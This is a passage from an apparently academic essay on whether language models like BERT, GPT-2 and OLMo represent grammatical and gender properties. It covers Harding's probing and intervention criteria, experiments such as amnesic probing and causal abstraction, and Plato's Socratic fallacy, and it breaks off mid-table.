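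The philosopher Rosa Cao, in a passage Yetman quotes, similarly demands that behaviour change "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". This seems right, though it relies somewhat on the researcher's judgement. Harding suggests that if an output gets worse in an unexpected way, the intervention probably broke the control condition, and so was not a proper ablate intervention. That will often be true, but a researcher who said it after every unwelcome result would never count any result against her hypothesis, so she should write down beforehand which sentences should change and how.

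### How close can an experiment get?

No real experiment can meet Harding's conditions exactly. She presents them as an ideal, and judges actual experiments by how nearly they approach it.

Requiring every plausible probe to agree guards against missing a real effect. If an intervention makes one probe err but the later layers extract the information in another way, BERT's output won't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use the information. Since nobody can train every possible probe, Harding recommends training several and treating them as a sample. This takes little compute because the probes can all reuse vectors that BERT has already computed. Another technique is to randomly set some of the vector's numbers to zero while a probe is learning, which forces the probe to extract the information from more than one place.

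Holding every other property fixed is harder still, because there are endlessly many of them and people may have no word for some. Harding suggests controlling for any property that features in a plausible rival explanation, and making the smallest change to the vector that has the intended effect. She also recommends comparing the intervention with random ones that move the vector equally far. If the intervention disturbs the other probes no more than a random one does, the disturbance may be tolerable.

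Existing methods for changing vectors all have shortcomings. In iterative null space projection, for example, a researcher trains a linear probe, removes from the vectors the information that probe used, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe succeeds. Later layers might still recover the information non-linearly. The method also removes more than the ablate condition requires, since it leaves the probes completely uncertain. Harding points out that removing the part of speech of "waltzes" might also disturb the vector's information about "danced". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites this criticism as a case where philosophy can improve the choice of experiment.

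A simpler method is to swap in a vector from another sentence, for example by replacing the vector for "waltzes" with the one for "mazurkas" in "John danced mazurkas across the room". *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) notes that pairs of natural sentences that differ in only one respect are hard to find, and sentences built from templates cover only a narrow range of language. Harding's deeper objection is that the swap corrects BERT's vector only if BERT correctly represents "mazurkas" as a noun, which is the kind of claim the experiment was supposed to test. If it doesn't, the researcher learns what BERT does when it has the vector for a different word.

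Harding prefers to adjust the vector in small steps that move the probe's output closer to the desired label. Researchers already do this with a single probe. She proposes adding a penalty whenever a step changes the output of probes for other properties, which builds the control condition into the calculation. This controls only for the properties on the researcher's list, but it at least aims to change the intended property alone, as the test requires.

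These demands pull against each other. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* warns that a more powerful intervention may do more "collateral damage", which makes it hard to say why the output changed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) turns the conflict into a score. Completeness, C, measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, S, how well it spares the others. Both run from 0 to 1, and the overall reliability is their harmonic mean:

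R = 2CS / (C + S).

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0. One with completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.1 scores only 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.5. The score makes experiments easier to compare, but someone still has to choose which properties selectivity covers.

The effect of changing an early layer is also harder to interpret, because the change passes through many other layers before it reaches the output. Later layers may replace the lost information from another source, or the altered vector may be so unlike anything the model normally computes that its behaviour becomes erratic. Harding suggests also checking the effect layer by layer, using the model's own final step to convert each layer's vector into a provisional prediction.

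### Unsure or wrong?

Harding's definition of misrepresentation seems to cover too much. Suppose BERT correctly classifies "John danced tangos" as grammatical, but the probes give "noun" a probability of only 0.6. A correct intervention raises this to 0.95, which cuts the divergence from 0.74 bits to 0.07, and the probability of "grammatical" rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Read literally, the definition implies that the original vector misrepresented "tangos". Yet the probes already favoured the right label, and BERT gave the right answer. It seems more natural to say that the vector represented "tangos" as a noun with low confidence.

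The usual probes never give a label a probability of exactly 1, so nearly every vector could be corrected at least slightly. If each correction improves BERT's output a little, nearly every vector is a misrepresentation.

Harding's informal remarks don't settle whether "tangos" is a case of misrepresentation. She writes that an incorrect representation typically leads the later layers to treat the input as having a label that it doesn't have, which would rule "tangos" out. But she also describes misrepresentation as a case where the later layers interpret the vector as giving probabilities "distinct from the true label distribution", and "tangos" fits that description. Her advice to look for misrepresentation where the model fails would keep "tangos" out of the experiment, but it doesn't help with a sentence that BERT gets wrong even though its vector leans weakly towards the right label.

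One repair would be to require that the probes favour a false label before the correction. This separates "waltzes" from "tangos", but it doesn't work for the doctor example. Neither "male" nor "female" is false of a doctor whose gender nobody has stated, so if GPT-3 made a mistake, it was being too sure. A map can mislead in the same way by showing a definite coastline where nobody has surveyed. The definition therefore needs to count unjustified confidence, but not hesitation, as an error. Measuring the distance from the true probabilities doesn't distinguish between them.

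The Misrepresentation criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, so it may rule out few patterns. If a pattern carries information about verbs and BERT uses it, it is hard to see why some vector in the pattern couldn't misrepresent a word. The criterion does exclude a property such as "word for which BERT computes a vector of this kind". BERT can't misrepresent a word as having that property, because any word for which it computes such a vector has the property by definition. Apart from such cases, the test for misrepresentation seems more useful for diagnosing particular errors than for deciding whether a pattern represents anything.

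### When two properties can't be separated

The control condition requires a researcher to change one property while holding the others fixed, which may be impossible if two properties nearly always occur together. Harding distinguishes this problem from the case where one vector merely carries information about both. Changing one of two correlated properties is easy if they have separate vehicles, while changing one of two unrelated properties could disturb the other if they share a vehicle.

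For V, the two properties to distinguish are "verb in this sentence" and "word that can serve as a verb". They usually occur together, but "waltzes" in John's sentence has only the second. Suppose the researcher pushes the vector for "waltzes" away from "verb in this sentence" and BERT then accepts the sentence. This result fits the explanation that V was wrong, but it fits equally well the explanation that the later layers misused V, because erasing V would also prevent the misuse.

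She can tell the two explanations apart only if she controls for the second property. She needs an intervention after which the probes no longer classify "waltzes" as a verb in this sentence but still classify it as a word that can be a verb. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the error was in the vector. To find such an intervention, she should train her probes on many sentences where the two properties differ, such as "the walks were long". Harding mentions the same remedy of running the experiment on inputs that separate the confounded properties.

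But every intervention that changes one property might change the other by the same amount. Taken strictly, Harding's definitions then don't settle which property the pattern represents, since no change to the vector counts as a correct intervention for either. She suggests that in some such cases the answer is "genuinely indeterminate". A failed attempt to separate the properties is weak evidence of indeterminacy, because the researcher may have used a clumsy method or too few sentences of the right kind. The evidence is stronger if many methods fail and the properties were also hard to tell apart in the model's training data.

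That seems a real possibility for M. If researchers could never separate "male" from "described in masculine words", they could still say that a state in GPT-3 influences how the model reads pronouns, and they could still remove the bias. But they would have no experimental reason to prefer "it represents the doctor as male" to the alternative. A philosopher might try to choose between them with a theory of content, for instance by asking which property explains why training favoured M. Harding acknowledges that her criteria "say little about how to fix determinacy of content".

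### Operationalisation first

Harding starts from conditions that rival theories of representation share and derives tests from them, without first settling what representation is. She calls this approach "operationalisation first", and intends the tests to suit both main kinds of teleosemantics as well as conceptual-role accounts.

This is why she denies that the criteria are necessary and sufficient. If they were, they would amount to a theory of representation, and everyone with a different theory would have to reject them. She does use "if and only if" to define the experimental tests, but only to specify what an experimenter should count as use or misrepresentation. Similarly, courts can apply the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers exactly, though nobody thinks that being drunk consists in exceeding it.

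In the first version, Harding held that the approximations make it a matter of degree whether a component represents a property. In the later version, she held that only the strength of the evidence comes in degrees. The later view is easier to defend. A blurred photograph is weaker evidence that a suspect was in the bank, but the blur doesn't make his presence there a matter of degree. She still holds that how much evidence is enough depends on researchers' "explanatory interests".

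In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four requirements for a state to count as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement by degrees, and the better it does so, the more helpful they think it is to regard the state as belief-like. They also want the states they identify to be useful to researchers, so a state that worked like a belief but that nobody could measure or interpret would not qualify. What counts as belief-like therefore depends partly on what people can do with the classification, whereas Harding's later version keeps the researcher's interests out of the definitions, except through the choice of task.

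### Choices the criteria still contain

The criteria still involve some philosophical commitments. To correct a vector, a researcher needs to know the right label, and for parts of speech the labels come from grammarians. If BERT sorts words into categories that only roughly match the grammarians' categories, the probe will still be fairly accurate, and the researcher may find a misrepresentation where BERT was correctly using a different category. A researcher who chooses the labels is therefore already guessing what the vectors represent.

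The Information criterion measures a statistical connection between vectors and labels, which suits informational accounts best. Williams and colleagues point out that structural accounts suggest ways to identify content that differ from Harding's. On those accounts, content depends on relations between vectors, which a probe that labels vectors one at a time doesn't test. Yetman regards structural correspondence as another way of carrying mutual information. That would bring the two approaches closer together, but experiments would still have to examine relations between vectors.

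Stipulating the task also lets Harding avoid saying what the model's function really is. She does this so that researchers can proceed without first explaining how vectors come to be about the world. For anyone who thinks that content depends on history, however, her tests are incomplete. Every probe and intervention would produce the same results for GPT-3 and its randomly generated twin, so if one passes the tests, the other does too, whatever Millikan's account implies about the twin. Someone who agrees with Millikan can still use the tests, but she has to add a condition about how the model came to have its parameters, and no experiment on the finished model can show whether that condition is met.

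## What have experiments on such claims found?

Harding invented the errors about "waltzes" and the doctor, so no experiment has explained them. But researchers have tested similar claims about grammar and gender in real models. They mostly use small models whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders cannot inspect the activation vectors of a model such as GPT-4.

### Probes that learn nonsense

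By 2019, many researchers had trained probes that identified parts of speech very accurately, and had taken this as evidence about the language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of the accuracy came from the probes themselves. They trained probes on the language model ELMo, using nearly 40,000 sentences in which annotators had labeled each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

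For comparison, Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a control task, in which each word has a random label that a probe can only memorise. For example, "dog" might be labelled an adverb everywhere it appears, and "quickly" a plural noun. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
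|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units predicted random labels nearly as accurately as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the grammatical labels is weak evidence about ELMo. With only ten hidden units, the probe did almost as well on the grammatical labels and much worse on the random ones.

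Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer a researcher takes to represent something. Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which helps it to memorise.

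Pimentel and colleagues point out a weakness in the control task, which gives a word such as "love" the same label every time, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well on the real labels largely by recognising words. To learn whether ELMo distinguishes the noun "waltzes" from the verb, one would need the probe's score on words that can be either, not just its average over all words.

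*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt that draws the labels from the language model itself. This method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Any vector that identifies a word also determines that word's random label, and the paper attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that vectors cannot carry information about random labels.

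Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a different score in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It is the length of the message needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. If a probe has to memorise a big table, the message is long even when the probe is accurate. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

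These studies all test only Harding's Information criterion. On a purely informational account, even the probe with 1,000 hidden units has found a representation, because the information is in the vectors however hard it is to extract. The results don't yet settle the question on the other accounts, which also require facts about what the later layers do, how training shaped the vectors, or how the vectors relate to one another.

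### Removing parts of speech from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses information by removing it. They took the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a word and applied iterative null space projection, which removes whatever successive linear probes can find. BERT's final step then had to predict the word from what was left.

Any damage to a vector might make BERT's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of randomly chosen directions. They counted a property as used only if the targeted removal did more harm than the random one. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94.1% of the time. Removing information about twelve broad parts of speech reduced this to 61.9%, while random removal reduced it to 89.7%. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy fell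 from 57.0% to 33.3% with the targeted removal and to 54.6% with the random one.

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy on visible words, to 94.2%. Across the six properties in the study, the probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that a probe can easily detect information that BERT's final step doesn't need. The researchers suggest that BERT may have used this information in an earlier layer.

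The result for parts of speech has held up less well. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, the original method removed 765 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, leaving almost nothing for BERT to use. LEACE, a more recent method that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use, needed to remove only 45 directions.

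| BERT's accuracy on visible words | 12 broad parts of speech | 45 finer parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Elazar and colleagues, targeted removal | 61.9% | 12.3% |
| Elazar and colleagues, random removal | 89.7% | 56.5% |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, same method, targeted | 73.0% | 14.6% |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, same method, random | 90.2% | 4.9% |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, LEACE, targeted | 90.2% | 71.0% |
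| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, LEACE, random | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal now did more harm than targeted removal for the finer parts of speech and for grammatical relations between words, so neither result counted as evidence that BERT uses these properties. With LEACE, targeted removal did more harm than random removal for all three properties. BERT's final step seems to use parts of speech, but the loss from removing the broad categories is about 4 points rather than 32.

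Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke the losses down by type of word. With LEACE, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but did not fall on verbs. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a sample as small as 52 verbs. The pattern is unsurprising, because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a verb leaves thousands. Predicting words is therefore a poor test of whether BERT uses the category "verb". Judging grammaticality, as in Harding's example, should depend on that category much more.

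Both studies test whether a model carries information and uses it. Neither tests for error, because neither corrected the vector of a word that BERT had misclassified and then checked the output. Phrase boundaries count as represented in BERT's last layer if carrying information is enough, but not if the state must also affect what the system does. An account based on function agrees with the experiment on parts of speech, since BERT's training rewarded predicting words. Testing a structural account would take a different experiment, on the relations between the vectors of different words.

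### Sentences that lead readers astray

Psychologists use garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure, to study how people process language. Someone who reads "After the politician signed the bill" will probably take "the bill" as the thing he signed. If the next word is "was", the bill must be the subject of a new clause, and readers slow down. As in the "waltzes" case, a reader can give a word the wrong role, but here the roles are subject and object rather than noun and verb.

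Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the states behind such readings in Pythia-70m, a very small model. After "bill", the model gave a higher probability to a comma, which fits the first reading, than to "was", which fits the second.

They used sparse autoencoders to find the relevant states. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by combining a few components from a large set, in this case 32,768. Researchers call the components "features" and name each one after the text that activates it most. Williams and colleagues argue that explanations in terms of features are representational explanations, and complain that researchers use "feature" both for the component and for what it stands for. They also note that different settings yield more or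 fewer features, and that there is no agreed way to tell which set of features is right.

For sentences like the one about the politician, Hanna and Mueller identified 65 features with a large effect on the choice between the comma and "was". Most responded to a single word, such as "the", but in the upper layers some responded to subjects, some to objects and some to the ends of clauses. The researchers then switched off the object features at "bill", turned up the subject features, and moved the activation of the end-of-clause features to "signed". After these changes, Pythia gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect.

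This is good evidence that features for subjects and objects influence Pythia's predictions, but it is far from a full explanation. Hanna and Mueller measured how well the selected features alone reproduced the model's preference, with 1 as a perfect score. They got 3.48 for these sentences and 0.20 for another type, such as "The guitarist knew the song", so the list must be missing many important features.

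They also found that features for both readings were active at once. A separate probe for sentence structure gave both readings a substantial probability in every layer but the last, where the probe worked poorly. If BERT is similar, the explanation "it took 'waltzes' for a verb" may be too simple. BERT might have kept both readings active and given too much weight to the wrong one.

Hanna and Mueller's last experiment, in which they asked models questions about complete garden-path sentences, comes closest to explaining an error. In "The boy fed the chicken smiled", somebody fed the chicken to the boy, so the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia could not do the task, but Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google, answered 71% and 83% of the questions correctly for two types of sentence. A natural explanation for its errors is that it still treats a subject as an object.

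When Hanna and Mueller changed Gemma's subject and object features, its answers hardly changed. Almost none of the features that had guided its next-word predictions affected its answers. The features that did affect them were mostly unrelated to grammar and favoured "yes" or "no". For example, some of those favouring "yes" also responded to phrases such as "Of course". Hanna and Mueller say they can't rule out that Gemma has other grammatical features that their search missed. An explanation much like Harding's was plausible, and Gemma did represent the relevant roles, but those representations still seem to have had little effect on its answers.

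That conclusion holds on any of the accounts, because it depends only on which changes affected the answers. What the features represent is more disputable. One of Pythia's features responds to objects and to nouns that follow prepositions. Neander holds that a state represents what it has the function of responding to, so on her account this feature might represent something like "noun after a verb or preposition". A conceptual-role account would consider the feature's effects on Pythia's predictions of what comes next, which favours "object". None of these experiments tested misrepresentation, because the text up to "signed the bill" still allows both readings, so neither is a mistake yet.

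### Gender in word vectors and in GPT-2

Research on gender started with simpler systems that assign each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues searched such vectors for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked people to rate the pairs. Ten raters considered "midwife : doctor" biased, and nine said the same of "nurse : surgeon". They then removed the gender direction from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral. Among the pairs found afterwards, "hostess : bartender" was rated biased most often, by eight raters.

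Their study concerns only the information in the vectors, because no later layers were using them. It also can't support a claim about the doctor in a particular story, since "doctor" has the same vector in every text. On an informational account, the vector might represent doctors in general as male, but if representation also requires that the vector be used, the study can't settle whether it does. Later researchers questioned whether treatments of this kind really remove the bias.

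Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, connected gender information with behaviour. They mainly studied GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They define the total effect of the replacement as

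13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

To find out which parts of GPT-2 transmit this effect, Vig and colleagues borrowed a method from medical statistics. A drug may help a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead her to take aspirin, which then affects her illness. The method separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin. In GPT-2, a single unit can have the same role as the aspirin. To measure the indirect effect through that unit, they left "nurse" in the prompt, gave the unit the value it would have had for "man", and measured the change in the ratio. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt and held the unit at the value it had for "nurse".

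The experiments found that a fairly small part of the network transmits much of the gender effect, and that some parts amplify one another. Larger models had larger effects. The pattern was similar but weaker in masked language models such as BERT.

These results are strong evidence that certain parts of GPT-2 affect its choice of pronoun, whichever account of representation one prefers, but weaker evidence that those parts represent gender. "Man" and "nurse" differ in more than gender, since only "nurse" names a job, and the borrowed value may carry any of these differences. In Harding's terms, the experiment lacks a control for other properties. It also does not distinguish a state that marks the nurse as female from a direct link between "nurse" and "she", because either would work through some of the model's units. A conceptual-role account would call for effects on more than pronouns,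 and a structural account would call for evidence about relations among states.

### Making a patient male

More recent work has changed gender in longer texts. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. In US studies, about 76% of people with multiple sclerosis are women, but 94% of the patients OLMo described were. For sarcoidosis, the figures were about 64% and 98%.

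They looked for the source by swapping activations, layer by layer. First they gave OLMo the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded part of what each layer computed for "Male". Then they inserted this into the run that produced the description. They scored each swap by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

score = (p* − p) / (1 − p),

where p and p* are the probabilities of "Male" before and after. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.55, for example, the score is 0.5. For gender, the best place was layer 18, at the end of the name of the disease.

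At its original strength, the inserted activation hardly affected the patients' gender. When Ahsan and colleagues multiplied it by two or more, every patient became male. One description changed from "Ms. Sarah Johnson" to "Mr. John Smith", but its list of past illnesses stayed much the same. Another language model rated the altered texts about as fluent as the originals. This is a rough version of Harding's control condition.

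The researchers then took the activation from the word "prostate" instead, in a request for a patient with prostate cancer, and it also made the other patients male. They tried it outside medicine too, in sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", which OLMo had continued with "she". For these sentences they increased the activation to five times its original strength, a value they had chosen using twenty other sentences. The pronoun changed to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences.

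In OLMo, an activation from "prostate" changed names in medical notes and pronouns in sentences about nurses. A direct link between "nurse" and "she" doesn't predict this, so OLMo very probably has some state that can influence many gendered words. The same method worked less well for race. Changing one layer had a limited effect, and changing eleven neighbouring layers together worked better.

Because the activation had to be amplified, the result shows that the later layers can respond to a strong signal of this kind, but not that a signal at normal strength produced the original bias. To test whether it did, one could weaken whatever marks the patient as female and see whether the descriptions become more balanced.

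Medical statistics also offer a standard that Harding's doctor example lacks. If the task is to produce a realistic range of patients, a correction for multiple sclerosis should lower the share of women from 94% to about 76%. The amplified activation lowered it to zero, which is further from 76% than the original share was. Ahsan and colleagues showed that they could change the patient's gender, but they didn't test whether a more accurate internal state would give more accurate descriptions.

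On all of the accounts, something in OLMo affects gendered language, but they may differ on whether it represents being male. Texts about the prostate are full of masculine words, so the activation could represent either being male or masculine wording. On accounts that fix content by success, the answer depends on what OLMo's training rewarded. If its later training favoured medically accurate answers, "male" is a better candidate than it was for the original GPT-3. On a conceptual-role account, the range of effects already supports "male". A structural account would require evidence that OLMo uses relations among such states.

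### Matching a model to an algorithm

Each of these experiments tests for one property. Causal abstraction tests a broader claim, that the steps inside a network match those of a simpler algorithm. A researcher writes down an algorithm with explicit intermediate steps, then looks for the part of the network that corresponds to each step. If the match is right, changing a part of the network should have the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm.

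The correct continuation of the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". An algorithm for such prompts might first record whether the giver was named first or second, then output the name in the other position. To test whether a model uses this algorithm, a researcher can take the internal state thought to record the giver's position from a run on another prompt, where the giver was named first, and insert it into the run on the mango prompt. If the model uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true.

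The state that records the giver's position may not be a single unit, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation vector as a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the recorded value. They swap only those numbers and then convert the list back into an activation vector. They usually train the map to make the predictions come true, and restrict it to linear functions, which can do little more than rotate the vector.

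Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They prove that any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, provided that a few conditions hold:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Every layer computes different vectors for different inputs.
- In every layer, each possible output has some vector that would produce it.
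- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

If every input gets its own vector, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the entire input from the vector and compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap. Since some vector makes the later layers produce that answer, the map can supply that vector. The predictions then come true because the map computes the answer, whatever the network does by itself.

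Sutter and colleagues went further than the proof in their experiments by including networks that couldn't do the task. With a complicated map, they perfectly matched the algorithm for the giver and receiver to language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They also matched it, though less well, to trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task. A model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map gave near-perfect matches at every stage, including before training.

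Linear maps were more informative. For the model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to think the information is stored linearly, but that they can't justify the inference. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they may have been performing part of the task too.

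### Tests that assume nothing about the code

Pimentel, who co-wrote the proof, had found a problem with unlimited probes, and the proof shows that interventions have it too. The problem arises if researchers may describe the vectors in any way they like. A test that every network passes, including one with random parameters, provides no evidence about any of them. To get evidence that BERT represents parts of speech, researchers must therefore assume something about how BERT would store them.

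Without such an assumption, Harding's own test would have the opposite problem, and hardly any model could pass it. She requires an intervention to change the output of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. If probes could be arbitrarily complicated, some would usually give the same answer whatever the researcher did to the vector. The test therefore depends on her suggestion that the probes be linear.

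Researchers also dispute the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information in non-linear form. They advise researchers to use linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, though there is no agreed method for doing so. The main accounts of representation don't settle whether a network stores parts of speech linearly. But accounts that require the network to use a representation suggest looking for a code that BERT's later layers can read.

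The accounts differ on whether the network with random parameters represents the giver's position. On a historical account it does not, because no training selected its states. Nor does it on an account that requires the network itself to exploit the information, if only the added map does so. A purely informational account implies that the vectors carry the information, since they differ for every input. If a perfect match were sufficient for representation, the network would represent the giver's position, and the same would hold for every other algorithm that solves the task.

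Testing on new words partly solves this problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low, evidently because it had memorised something about the training names. A researcher studying "waltzes" could likewise fit her map or probe to words such as "walks" and "marches" and test it on "waltzes" and "tangos". Success on the new words would be better evidence that BERT has a common way of marking verbs.

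## Must one know what representation is before judging that a model represents something?

Sutter and colleagues' proof implies that nobody can test whether BERT represents parts of speech without first assuming something, for example that BERT stores them linearly. But an assumption about storage is not a view about what representation is. Harding goes further, arguing that because a researcher must know what would count as representing a property, she needs an account of representation. Readers of Plato have argued for decades about a similar inference.

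### The Socratic fallacy

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for the death of a hired labourer, and he is certain that this is the holy thing to do. Socrates says that nobody would risk such a thing without clearly knowing what holiness is, and asks him to define it. In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a fallacy in conversations like this one. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two assumptions that Geach objected to. In simpler words, they are:

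- Nobody can know that something is F without being able to say in general what it is to be F.
- It is no use trying to work out what F is from examples of F.

Burnyeat explains in *Examples in epistemology* that the second assumption follows from the first, since someone who cannot define F cannot be sure that the examples are genuine. Geach thought the first assumption was plainly false, because people know many things without being able to define the words they use to state them. Most drivers know that a road map represents roads, though few could define representation. If Harding's step relied on the first assumption, it would fail for the same reason.

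Geach thought that people sometimes need definitions. Two people can have a useful discussion, he held, if they agree on most of the examples and are looking for a criterion that fits them, or if they agree on a criterion and want to know whether it covers a certain example. But if they agree on neither, they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

Several scholars, including Gerasimos Santas and Gregory Vlastos, have defended Socrates by attributing to him the weaker principle that people need a definition only for controversial cases. Anyone can recognise an ordinary holy act, but prosecuting one's father is a hard case that calls for an expert. This principle would suit Harding better. A driver may not need an account of representation to know that a map represents roads, but an activation vector is a much harder case.

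Wolfsdorf rejects the weaker principle as a reading of Plato, because the dialogues also undermine people's confidence about ordinary cases. For example, most Greeks would have counted harming an enemy as just, but Socrates argues in the *Republic* that it is never just to harm anyone. This objection concerns what Plato's Socrates believed, so the weaker principle could still be true.

But the weaker principle has a problem too. A definition settles a disputed case only if people can agree on the definition more easily than on the case, and people who disagree about a hard case often disagree about the definition as well. Suppose one researcher accepts Shea's account and so says that V misrepresented "waltzes", while another accepts Neander's and so says that it didn't. Asking them for an account of representation will show them where their disagreement comes from, but it won't settle it.

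Burnyeat's reading of Socrates suggests how an inquiry can proceed without certainty. Socrates tests each proposed definition against examples that the other speaker accepts, but the speaker may also withdraw an example that doesn't fit. The speaker needs some beliefs about the examples to start with, but neither the examples nor the definition has to be beyond doubt. William Prior, in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, adds that Plato's demanding notion of knowledge requires anyone who claims to know something to be able to explain it. By that standard, a researcher without an account of representation couldn't *know* that BERT represents verbs, but she could still have good evidence that it does, which is usually all that scientists ask for.

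### Are language models a disputed case?

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes disputes about what these models can do as "starkly polarized". Some researchers see genuine intelligence where others see pattern matching, and they don't agree on how to decide who is right. By Geach's test, disagreement on both points could make discussion futile.

However, there is more agreement about representation than about intelligence. According to Millière and Buckner, theories that try to explain representation in scientific terms have converged on two conditions: a state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. Harding and Yetman both require this much. On Harding's criteria, whether a state represents a property also depends on the task. Yetman objects that this makes claims about representation less general and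 therefore less explanatory. He also rejects Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still enable a system to succeed at a particular task. But both could agree, based on the same experiment on BERT, that some state carries information about verbs and affects the output.

Some cases are also more disputed than others because of what the model is said to represent. Millière and Buckner find converging evidence that language models represent grammatical features, and treat whether the models represent anything outside language as a further question.

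Yet they think even a claim about grammar needs a theory at one point, because probes and interventions can show that a state carries information and affects the output, but not that it can be correct or incorrect. To show that, they argue, researchers need a theory of what the state is supposed to be about, usually one that appeals to what training selected it for. Without a theory, nobody can distinguish a representation from a state that merely transmits a causal influence. Once researchers have a standard of correctness, they can run a test like Harding's for misrepresentation.

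No measurement can show by itself that a state is wrong, but the standard doesn't have to come from a theory. A teacher can mark a spelling mistake without any theory of what makes a spelling correct. Similarly, everyone agrees that "waltzes" is a noun in John's sentence, though they may disagree about whether V was supposed to mark verbs or words that can be verbs. Spelling is different here, because the teacher can ask a pupil which word she meant to write, whereas nobody can ask BERT what V was for. If experiments can't settle this either, the researcher will need some theory of content.

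### Do scientists agree on the examples?

Agreement on examples could make up for disagreement about criteria. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* gives some evidence of how much agreement there is. Favela and Machery emailed 14,338 invitations, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised their survey online. They received 736 completed surveys, then excluded some participants, such as those who couldn't say what the survey had been about. Their published statistics imply that about 520 people remained, of whom roughly 180 were neuroscientists, 160 psychologists and 180 philosophers.

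Each participant read four short stories about experiments in which researchers recorded the brain's response to things such as pictures of faces. After each story, participants rated their agreement with six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The descriptions said that the brain activity represented the faces, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

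| Study | What differed between participants' stories | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
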